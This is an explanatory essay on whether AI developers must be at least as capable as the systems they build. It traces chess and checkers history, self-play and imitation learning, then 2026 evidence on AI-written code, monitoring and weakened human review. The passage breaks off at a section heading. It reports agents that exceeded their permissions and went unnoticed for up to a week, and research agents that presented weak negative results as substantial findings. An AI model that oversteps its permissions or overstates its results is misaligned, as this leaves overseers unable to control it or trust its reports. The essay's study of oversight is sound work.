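# Must the developers of an AI system be at least as capable as the system they build?

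## What does the claim say, and who counts as a developer?

The principle that developers should be at least as capable as the AI system they build is a proposed condition for building AI safely. The developers are the people responsible for designing, training and releasing the system, and capability means how well a person, team or system performs a stated kind of task. The principle covers several claims, and someone can accept one and reject the rest.

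The developers of Deep Blue, a chess computer built at IBM, were weaker players than the machine. In February 1996 it lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by four games to two. Three weeks later a reporter asked the developers whether any of them had ever beaten it. "Any cheap commercial program can thrash me", answered Joseph Hoane, one of the programmers, in Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. He could recall only one win by anyone on the team, when Murray Campbell, its best player, beat Deep Blue's predecessor. Campbell rates his own play at expert level, which is below master, in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006). Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) had already said that a chess machine might defeat its designer, and that the designer could easily weaken its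 play.

This was harmless partly because the rules of chess settle who has won, so a beginner can check the result of a game far beyond their own skill. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* describes how the makers of a strong chess program give up predicting its exact moves but grow more confident that it will win. In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky adds that Deep Blue's programmers had good grounds for believing that it was trying to win, because they knew how it searched through possible moves. A bad move also could do no damage outside the game. And people kept some decisions for themselves. The program never accepted draws, so when Kasparov offered one in game five, the team had to decide. They refused and lost the game, and Hoane called the refusal the only human error of the match.

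The principle starts to matter where these conditions fail. Suppose a system writes treatment plans, or software for a bank. No set of rules determines whether the work is good, bad work may do harm before anyone notices, and the system's aims came from training rather than from a programmer writing them. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the extreme case, in which people might not recognise a solution even if someone told it to them in advance. It compares them to a person from the eleventh century looking at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner.

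### Training, feedback, oversight and alignment

Campbell and his colleagues put much of Deep Blue's chess knowledge into a formula that scored positions. Developers of current AI systems write far less of the behaviour themselves. They set up a program with billions of adjustable numbers and run an automatic procedure, called training, that gradually changes the numbers to bring the outputs closer to what the developers want. They first train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to predict the next piece of a text.

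Training by feedback usually follows. The system produces answers, a person or an automatic test scores them, and training makes the system more likely to give the kinds of answer that scored well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common version, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences and then does most of the scoring. Either way, the system learns to give answers that score well, and these are good answers only to the extent that the scorer can tell good from bad.

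Oversight means judging a system's behaviour, and the overseer is whoever judges it. During training, the overseer's judgments shape the system. Once the system is in use, the overseer decides whether to accept an output, correct it or switch the system off. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) list the forms of supervision as labels, reward signals and critiques. They define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills.

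Alignment, in the broad sense, means that a system puts its capability to the uses its developers intend. Bowman and colleagues call a language model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as a little further training on good examples, gets it to perform well, since that suggests it already had most of the skill. They call it misaligned if it is capable in this sense but still does the task badly when simply asked. The distinction matters here because even a large gap in capability between a system and its developers, in either direction, doesn't settle whether the system is aligned.

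### Four claims under one name

The principle seems to have no standard statement or accepted name. Arbital's *Principles in AI alignment* defines a principle as something we want of the AI as a whole, which does not cover the builders' own ability. Parts of the idea do have identifiable defenders, and it helps to consider those parts separately.

The possibility claim is the factual claim that a system cannot surpass its makers. If it were true, a rule against building superior systems would be pointless. A single system that outperforms its makers at a stated task refutes the unrestricted form of the claim, and such systems have existed for decades. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, learning programs for checkers clearly outplayed the people who had programmed them. He was arguing against what he took to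 be the popular view, that only what someone has put into a machine can come out of it.

Some narrower, related claims do hold. One is that a writer cannot create a convincing character much smarter than the writer, a rule that Arbital's *Vinge's Law* credits to the novelist Vernor Vinge. Another is a theorem in Alexander's *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020) about idealised machines that know every logical consequence of what they know. If one such machine builds another without help, knows its complete code, and knows that everything the new machine knows is true, then the builder ranks strictly higher on a scale of mathematical knowledge, which roughly measures how large an infinite number each machine can describe. It ranks higher because it can take everything the new machine could ever list on the subject, be sure that it is correct, and go one step beyond it.

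The theorem holds under its assumptions but applies to fewer cases than it first appears to. Alexander allows that the new machine may be faster and better at solving problems. He also shows that two builders can get around the theorem if each keeps part of the code secret from the other. No developer of a language model knows that everything the model has learned is true, so the theorem's main condition fails for the systems people are actually building.

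Read as a literal requirement, the claim prohibits anyone from building a system more capable than its developers. It would have forbidden Deep Blue, the checkers program and the pocket calculator. Because it is a norm, no experiment can refute it directly, but evidence can show that it draws the line in the wrong place. Every harmless system that outdoes its makers counts against it, as does every harmful system that its makers could easily have outperformed. Leading developers have openly aimed to build systems that the requirement would forbid. In a passage that *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* quotes with approval, OpenAI asked how to ensure that "AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent", which shows that the company expects its systems to surpass it.

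Under the oversight requirement, whoever trains or checks a system must be able to judge its work correctly, using any available help. Deep Blue easily meets this requirement, but a system that writes proofs no one can check, even with tools, does not. This part of the principle has the most support among researchers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Supervising AI Growth*, Paul Christiano, who works on supervising advanced AI, holds that researchers and operators must learn to measure how well machines do what people want. *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization* (2025) connects the lack of informed oversight with systems that seek power or only pretend to be aligned.

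According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Article 14 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, resist trusting it automatically, override it and stop it. These requirements don't include being able to do the system's work as well as the system does.

The oversight requirement would be stricter than safety needs if systems trained on poor judgements reliably behaved well, and too weak if systems still misbehaved in use after their overseers had judged every answer correctly.

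The comprehension requirement is that the people responsible for a system must be able to explain what they built and how. Wiener wanted human understanding to keep pace with the machine's performance. The closest named principle is Arbital's *Understandability principle*, which holds that the more developers understand of what goes on inside their AI, the more likely they are to succeed in aligning it. This principle sets no threshold, and Arbital concedes that its broadest form is close to a slogan that everyone applauds. A requirement with a threshold would forbid the release of systems that their developers cannot explain. A long record of safe service from systems that nobody could explain would count against such a requirement, as would a finding that well-understood systems fail as often as poorly understood ones.

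The comprehension requirement has to specify how much developers must be able to explain. Deep Blue's makers knew how they had built it and how it searched, but Campbell said it was hard to explain why it had made particular moves, since each came out of a search through something like 20 billion moves. If comprehension meant predicting every output, the comprehension requirement would amount to the literal one, because a person who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play those moves and be at least as strong. Defenders of the comprehension requirement therefore have to mean something short of full prediction, such as knowing a system's goal and where it is likely to fail.

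### What "at least as capable" leaves open

Only the literal requirement needs a comparison between developers and system, and that comparison requires specifying the tasks, the people and the date. Capability varies from task to task. Campbell said before the second Deep Blue match that the machine and the champion had such different strengths that it was hard to see how they would match up. Alexander, defending his own scale, grants that intelligence may be inherently multi-dimensional. The table below uses invented figures for the percentage of test problems each party gets right.

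| Task | One engineer | Whole team | Team with AI tools | System at release | System a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 20 | 50 | 75 | 70 | 85 |
| Repairing software | 60 | 80 | 92 | 75 | 88 |
| Reading medical scans | 10 | 25 | 60 | 65 | 80 |
| Judging whether a plan is safe | 70 | 85 | 85 | 50 | 67 |
| Average | 40 | 60 | 78 | 65 | 80 |

Whether the developers match the system depends partly on which tasks are counted. On judging plans, even the lone engineer stays ahead of the system throughout. On medical scans, no version of the developers ever catches up, which is unsurprising because they are not doctors. On average, the whole team scores 60 at release and the system scores 65. Without the scans, the team leads by 72 to 65, although no one's abilities have changed. A rule requiring parity on every task would stop the system because of the scans alone, even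 for a team with tools.

The definition of a task also includes the time allowed. A person with paper and unlimited time could in principle work through Deep Blue's program by hand and find its move. Wiener noted that machines often outperform people through speed and precision, without being more intelligent.

The verdict depends just as much on who counts as a developer. With AI tools, the team's average rises from 60 to 78, and the team passes. Chung-Jen Tan, who managed the Deep Blue team, described the match as one person using a brain against many people using a tool. IBM also hired a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, to teach the machine how chess players think, according to USCF Sales' *Deep Blue vs. Kasparov*. If he counts as a developer, the gap between the makers and the machine shrinks considerably. Campbell recalled that very few people in computer chess were at the top in both chess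 and computing, and that most were very good at one and adequate at the other. A rule about individuals would therefore have excluded nearly everyone in the field, while a rule about teams would encourage developers to hire one specialist per task.

In an experiment by Bowman and colleagues, whether people knew less than a language model also depended on which person was tested. The researchers wanted participants who knew less than the model, and gave five people 100 exam questions from many subjects. Without help, four of them averaged 57 per cent. The fifth scored 84 per cent, better than the model's best result, and the researchers left that person out of the analysis.

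The comparison also depends on which tools the developers may use. If they may use a copy of the system itself, they can always submit the copy's answer, and they do worse than the system only when they wrongly overrule the copy. The literal requirement then rules out almost nothing. If they may not use any tools, the comparison describes a way of working that few developers still follow.

It is also unclear whose capability the rule should concern, and on two views the developer's own would not be enough. Article 26 of the AI Act places the duty to assign competent overseers on the deployer, the organisation that uses a system, which may have played no part in building it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues for outside oversight, so that people other than a system's developers and owners can understand how it works and how its owners are using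 it.

The date of the comparison matters because systems change. In the table, the team with tools passes at release, when it scores 78 to the system's 65, but fails a year later, when the system scores 80. Wiener's checkers programs overtook their developers within 20 hours of play. If the rule applied before training, developers would not find out too late, but they would have no system to measure and would have to rely on forecasts. Forecasts about computer chess were wrong in both directions. Campbell remembered people predicting that programs would level off at a rating of around 2200, the level of a master, then at 2400, then at 2500, and redrawing the curve each time a program passed the mark. In 1990 members of the Deep Blue group published a graph that many readers took to promise a rating of 3200 by 1992, well above Kasparov's 2800. The machine still lost to Kasparov in 1996, though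 Campbell protested that the group had only said what would happen if present trends continued.

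## Can people build a system more capable than themselves?

Deep Blue could outplay everyone who built it, so the claim that a system cannot surpass its makers is false for chess. The argument behind that claim seems to apply to every machine, and examining how it fails shows where a system's extra capability comes from.

Ada Lovelace gave the argument its classic form in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It seems to follow that no machine can achieve a result that people don't already know how to achieve. Burck (1964) similarly argued in *Will the Computer Outwit Man* that a computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of the program and data people feed into it.

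Burck's description is accurate, but it doesn't limit how capable a machine can be. The theorems of geometry follow from Euclid's axioms, yet someone can learn the axioms in an afternoon without knowing most of the theorems. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine which side, if either, can force a win from any position, but nobody knows the answer for the opening position. A machine that works out more of the rules' consequences than its makers can will play better than they do, even if, strictly speaking, everything in it came from them. Alexander's theorem that a builder must outrank the machine it builds avoids this objection only by assuming that the builder already knows every consequence of what it knows.

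### Samuel's checkers program

Wiener objected most to what people inferred from the old argument. They concluded that a machine made by people must stay under human control, and that people could interfere or change its policy at any time, so they dismissed warnings about automation. Wiener argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His main evidence was the checkers programs, which he thought showed originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted features of a position, although the programmer had fixed the list of features.

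Arthur Samuel, who had written such a program at IBM, replied in *Science* in September 1960. In a passage abridged in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except when it malfunctions. He held that any intentions it appears to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer set.

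This claim is surprising coming from Samuel, who had reported a year earlier that a computer could learn, in only 8 or 10 hours of machine play, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program.

Samuel's program usually looked at least three moves ahead, and up to 20 when captures were possible. It scored the positions it reached and chose its move assuming the opponent would always make the most damaging reply. The score came from a formula that multiplied numerical features of the position by weights and added the results. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, and the formula used 16 at a time. The program had to learn which features to use, how much each should count, and whether each should raise or lower the score.

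The program learned by comparing the formula's score for a position with the score it got slightly later by looking ahead. Looking ahead usually gives a better estimate, so a difference between the two meant the formula had probably misjudged the position, and the program adjusted the weights. It did much of this while playing against a second version of itself, whose formula stayed fixed during each game. When the learning version did well enough, the program copied its formula to the other version. After the learning version had lost several games, usually three, the program made a drastic change to that version's formula, in case it had reached a dead end.

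Samuel chose not to add standard openings or other expert knowledge. In one series of tests, many of the features started with the wrong sign, so the formula counted advantages as disadvantages or the reverse, and the program had detected the errors after 13 or 14 games. The final formula therefore contained judgements about checkers that Samuel had not made. He had found some useful features more or less by accident, and these had no connection with ordinary checkers lore.

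Samuel's checkers program was never as strong as its reputation. In 1962 it won a much-publicised game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM called one of the nation's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reports that Nealey had not yet won even the Connecticut championship and that both sides blundered. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two players contesting the world championship. These losses don't show that people cannot build a system more capable than themselves, because that depends on how the program played against its maker.

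Samuel could still consistently claim that he had set the program's goal. A fixed term in its formula always counted a lead in pieces as good, and learning could not change that. With the term's sign reversed, he noted, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, and learning would only have made it better at giving pieces away. Without the term, the program could have made the formula agree perfectly with the look-ahead by counting the squares on the board, a number that never changes and has nothing to do with playing well.

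Samuel seems to have held both views for the rest of his career. In draft comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern with the dangers of automation almost paranoid, and endorsed Wiener's older opinion that the danger lay in human stupidity and not in any independent will of the machine. He also wrote there that computers were already handling, or soon would handle, many tasks once thought to belong to people. The claim that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" is defensible as a statement about whose purposes a program serves, at least where a programmer has written the goal in by hand, but Samuel's own results refute it as a statement about how well the program performs.

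### Ashby's mechanical chess player

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics, had already taken on the argument in a 1952 paper, "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?". If the designer plays chess badly, a machine that only follows the designer's ideas about good moves will probably make the same mistakes. So the designer adds random variation, which leads the machine to try ways of playing that the designer would never have thought of. Most of them are useless, but the machine plays them anyway, drops the ones that lose, keeps the ones that win, and varies those again.

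The designer only has to build in the rules, which determine who has won, and never has to recognise a good move. The machine is therefore not limited to the designer's own standard of play. The editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected papers, concludes that the machine's real designer is the combination of the person who built it and the environment that sends it information.

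In a 1956 article in the same chapter, Ashby explained how this could happen without anything coming from nothing. A stoker who shovels coal into a furnace keeps a whole factory running, though a medieval engineer might have argued that no machine worked by a man could put out more work than the man put in. Energy is conserved at every stage, but the stoker's small effort releases the much larger supply in the coal. Ashby thought that a small choice could set off a larger one in the same way. If he hesitates between the only two plumbers he knows, his decision is a choice of one bit, the amount of information in a single yes or no. His secretary then picks that plumber's number out of a directory of 50,000, which is a choice of 15.6 bits.

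Ashby thought producing ideas was the easy part. He calculated that if someone read the collisions of air molecules as a code, the identity cos²x + sin²x = 1 would appear in every cubic centimetre of air more than 100,000 times a second. The air would produce false equations just as readily, whereas mathematicians reject them.

When Ashby presented his argument at one of the Macy conferences on cybernetics, the engineer Julian Bigelow objected that randomness adds no information, and another engineer, Jerome Wiesner, that a machine could do as well by searching systematically. Both were right about randomness, because a stream of random numbers contains no knowledge of chess, and a machine that tried every possible setting in a fixed order would also find the good ones.

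But Ashby's conclusion doesn't depend on randomness, because the information comes from the results of the games. Suppose that one of 1,024 possible settings plays best. Singling it out takes 10 bits, and the designer need not have any of them, since each game the machine wins or loses can supply up to one bit. A more general version of Ashby's argument therefore survives the objections. A machine can outplay its designer if it has some way of producing candidates, random or not, and a test that picks out better play than the designer's. Wiesner's point even helps Ashby, because it extends the argument to machines with no random element.

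The search also has to finish in a practical amount of time. Ashby imagined a problem with a thousand components, each of which could take a hundred values. Testing every combination would take 100 to the power of 1,000 tests, which no computer could ever complete. If each component could be tested on its own, 100,000 tests would be enough, and at one a second they would take little more than a day. He argued that many real problems have enough structure to need far fewer tests than the worst case, though he could not show how many fewer. So what a machine can reach in this way is limited by how long the search takes and how good the test is, not by the designer's own skill at the task.

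### Complexity without a more complex maker

Makers always seem more complicated than what they make, as a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts, and this intuition also suggests that people cannot build a system more capable than themselves. The mathematician John von Neumann argued in lectures in the late 1940s that makers are more complicated than their products only below a certain threshold of complexity.

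He imagined a machine made up of a constructor that builds whatever a coded description specifies, a copier that duplicates descriptions, and a controller. The controller has the constructor build a new machine and the copier duplicate the description, then puts the duplicate inside the new machine. If the description covers the whole original machine, the result is a complete replica that can also reproduce. If the description also includes an extra part, the new machine is more complicated than its parent and can still reproduce. Machines too simple to contain all this equipment can only make things simpler than themselves.

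A machine with more parts is more complex, but it may be worse at every task. Von Neumann's construction also does not explain where a useful additional part would come from. Errors in copying the description can supply one. Most errors will do nothing or break the machine, but a few will help, and the machine's descendants will inherit those.

Natural selection works this way. Copying errors produce variants, and the variants that leave more offspring spread. Ashby saw the closest formal similarity between this process and the selection in his machine. Natural selection involves no understanding, but it produced human beings, some of whom worked out how it operates. So a process can produce a capable system without any understanding of what that system can do. Evolution took billions of years, however, and it doesn't show how quickly engineers could do something similar.

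### Learning by playing against itself

AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess from the rules alone, without any human games. It relied on a neural network, a trained program of the same general kind as a language model. For a given position, the network suggested promising moves and estimated who would win, though its suggestions were useless at first.

Before each move, AlphaZero searched ahead, using its network to decide which lines to follow. This search usually found a better move than the network's initial suggestion. Training then adjusted the network so that its suggestions came closer to the moves the search had chosen, and its estimates came closer to the results of the games. The improved network made the next searches better, and those searches produced better training examples. Since the program played against itself, its opponent improved at the same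 rate. Samuel's program had also learned from the difference between its initial evaluation of a position and the result of looking ahead.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) recall in *Transcendence* that AlphaZero far surpassed Stockfish, until then a world champion chess engine. Its developers' own skill at chess made no difference; they provided the rules, the learning procedure and the computing power.

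Self-play relies on the rules of chess to score every game, so it would not work on its own for treatment plans, which have no such rules.

### Learning from weaker players

Language models start out by imitating human text. Imitation seems to best support the claim that people can't build a system more capable than themselves, since a perfect imitator of mediocre chess players should play mediocre chess. Zhang and colleagues tested this.

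The researchers trained several transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on games played by people on Lichess, a free chess server. Lichess rates players on a scale similar to Elo, the standard chess scale, on which the difference between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. The researchers trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The models learned only to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The researchers never gave them the rules, showed them a board, or rewarded them for winning.

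Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, set to three strengths. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though Zhang and colleagues also give about 1450 for the first. Under the Elo formula, a model rated 1450 to 1500 would be expected to score about 93 to 95 per cent against a player rated 1000. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

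Even the two successful models surpassed their teachers only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its moves. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move, including blunders, with the probability it has learned from the data. Close to zero, it almost always plays the most probable move. The researchers prove that, in their idealised setting, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 cannot beat the best of the players it imitates, because its score is an average of theirs and an average cannot exceed the highest score in it.

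Choosing the most probable move, by contrast, amounts to taking a vote. Suppose three advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 34.3 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and exactly two are right 44.1 per cent of the time (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3). The majority is therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time, more often than any single adviser. With five such advisers, the majority is right 83.7 per cent of the time.

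The gain depends on the advisers making different mistakes. If all three learned from the same faulty textbook and get the same questions wrong, the majority is right 70 per cent of the time, no better than one adviser alone. Voting can even do worse than a single adviser. Each adviser gets 30 out of 100 questions wrong, which makes 90 mistakes in all. If exactly two advisers are wrong whenever a mistake occurs, the majority is wrong on 45 questions and right on only 55.

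Zhang and colleagues also consider teachers who are good at different things. For example, one player might be perfect in openings and another in endings, with each moving at random in the other part of the game. If every position has ten possible moves, one of them best, and openings and endings are equally common, each player finds the best move 55 per cent of the time. When their play is averaged, the best move has a probability of 55 per cent in every position, and each of the others has 5 per cent. A model that samples from this average at temperature 1 does no better than either player, but a model that always takes the most probable move plays perfectly.

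In Stockfish's evaluations of the games, lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, from 37.8 to just under 40 per cent. Most of the gain came from large improvements in a few positions, as one would expect if the vote removes occasional blunders.

The explanation for the third model's failure is less well supported. The researchers suggest that players rated 1000 play like 1500-rated players who make random slips, but that 1500-rated players don't play like 2000-rated players who make random slips. They found that moves varied less in the datasets with higher rating limits, as would be expected if those datasets contained fewer independent mistakes. But they compared just three datasets, and they could measure variety only in positions that came up more than 100 times, which excluded most of the middle of the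 game.

They also caution that removing errors is no evidence that a model could find solutions that a human expert could not devise. If every weak player makes the same mistake, the vote won't correct it. They relate their finding to weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels outperforms the weaker model. AlphaZero didn't have the limits of a vote, because it could test moves that no human player had proposed.

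The claim that people can't build a system more capable than themselves is therefore false, even for some systems that learn only by imitating people they end up surpassing. The people Wiener criticised relied on this claim when they assumed that machines would stay under control, so they need another reason to expect that. But refuting the claim doesn't show that a system more capable than its makers is dangerous. The learning procedure that made Samuel's program better than Samuel at checkers would have made it just as good at giving its pieces away if that had been its goal.

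## Are today's developers still as capable as their systems?

Ashby's machine could outplay its designer because the results of its games separated good play from bad. In late 2026, AI systems mostly outperform their developers on tasks that have such a test. People still seem to be better at choosing what to work on and at abandoning a failed approach. It is much less clear whether they understand what AI is building for them.

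### Tasks with a clear test

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, with answers that a computer can check. When it launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's leading model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The problems come from so many branches of mathematics that probably no single mathematician could match this score.

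Systems are also ahead of their developers at some of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test that the company runs on every Claude model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. It doesn't estimate what the researcher could achieve in a month, so the comparison may partly reflect how quickly the model works.

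Security flaws are also easy to verify, because someone can usually confirm one by exploiting it. In its first weeks of searching important software, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and fixing them became the bottleneck. Anthropic gives no figure for human experts searching the same software, but its own staff probably couldn't have kept up.

A literal requirement that covered any of these tasks would probably prohibit systems that OpenAI and Anthropic already use.

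### Research without a clear test

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

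This figure shows that people were still steering the work, but it doesn't show that they could have done it better. Researchers may have rescued a failing task in some interventions and only stated a preference in others. The figure also leaves out the tasks that failed. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up only a tiny part of what its agents write.

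Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, compared agents with researchers more directly. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions and rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

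The agents did all the engineering without human help, and they proposed directions that closely resembled the original authors'. They dismissed these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. Each left more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

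The agents also had to send their drafts to AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, none of the agents' own reviews recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. So AI systems could recognise much of what was wrong with the papers, at least when reviewing them. But the agents responded poorly to the criticism, adding caveats when a good researcher would have started again.

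Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The graders had spent months on their research, while the agents had six days. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but they didn't test Astra, which OpenAI has since released.

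Some evidence from Anthropic suggests that the human lead in judgement is shrinking. The company found 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had made a poor choice. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the researcher's choice or the model's was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the result doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The rise between the two models is more informative, since both faced moments chosen in the same way.

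### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Anthropic says its share was more than 80 per cent in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but anyone trying to understand the code still has eight times as much to read.

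Anthropic has also estimated how much of its research and development Claude "leads". Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, redirects it and approves the result. The share Claude led rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

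According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the measure from internal records such as Slack messages. The company acknowledges that its own models did the rating. Models might overrate or underrate their own contribution, so the 26 per cent is uncertain. Still, such a steep rise probably reflects a real change in how people there work. More importantly, Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition of leading a task doesn't require the supervising person to understand the work. People can approve a result because it runs and the numbers look right.

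Some AI developers admit that they no longer follow their own work closely. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are individual remarks, and neither company has published a measure of how well its staff understand the work they approve.

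People couldn't read everything that AI agents now do. Mint reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked over 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. A separate system looks for problems afterwards and picks out roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person.

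This might be enough if the automatic monitors are reliable, but developers can be slow to learn that something has gone wrong. In several incidents in 2026, agents exceeded their permissions and developers found out only afterwards, in one case about a week later.

### How closely people review AI's code

Programmers usually submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes that colleagues can review before the changes become part of a program. People traditionally came to understand other people's code by reviewing it.

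*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company sells a customer support platform and is not a leading AI developer, but it adopted AI tools enthusiastically and set no limits on their use. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as attributable to AI.

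The company reached its goal in the tenth month, when its engineers were merging on average about 2.3 times as many pull requests as before. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with an automatic AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39 to about 21 per cent. Most of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment.

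Suppose the company had 100 pull requests at the start and 310 at the end. At these rates, the number that nobody reviewed would rise from 11 to about 99, and the number that received a written comment would rise from 39 to about 65. So people reviewed more in total, but the amount of code grew much faster.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before. The share of pull requests they merged stayed roughly flat, drifting down from 91 to 85 per cent. If reviewers had started accepting everything, one would expect that share to rise, although developers may have lowered it by abandoning more of their own AI-written changes.

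These results count against the idea that less human review quickly leads to broken software. But the researchers warn that the merge rate means little once review has become more lenient or automatic, and that neither measure captures hidden defects, serious incidents or how hard the code will be to maintain. The measures also don't show whether people understand the software, which can keep working long after they have stopped understanding it.

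Bodkin and colleagues examined openly published code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers, and compared the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026. By the end, they found traces of AI in 17 per cent of pull requests, which is a minimum because much AI use leaves no trace. The typical regular contributor was submitting 183 per cent more code than in the first quarter of 2024.

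Another person formally reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no detected AI use, a share that held steady. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with detected AI use, but this gap vanished when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. The number of comments reviewers left per thousand lines fell more. By June 2026 it was down to 36 per cent of its early 2024 level on changes with detected AI use, and 46 per cent on the rest.

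Reviewers may be working as hard as before. If code output nearly triples and comments per line fall to between a third and a half of their old level, the total number of comments hardly changes. This calculation is rough because the figures cover somewhat different sets of code, but it fits what He and colleagues found at their company. The typical reviewer there still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. People seem to have a fairly fixed amount of attention for review, and with AI they spread it over more code.

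Review was much rarer for 42 accounts that submitted at least 300 changes in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and less than 30 per cent in some later quarters. However, Bodkin and colleagues chose these accounts by volume, so AI may not have caused the drop. When they followed the same active projects throughout, the later figure was about 40 per cent.

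Other studies of pull requests give a mixed picture. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects were closed without any explicit review. But in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of the five coding agents drew more comments on average than those from humans. The number of comments is a poor measure of understanding, since a confused reviewer may write many and an expert none. Partly for this reason, Bodkin and colleagues propose examining developers in person on what they have built.

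### Losing the skill to supervise

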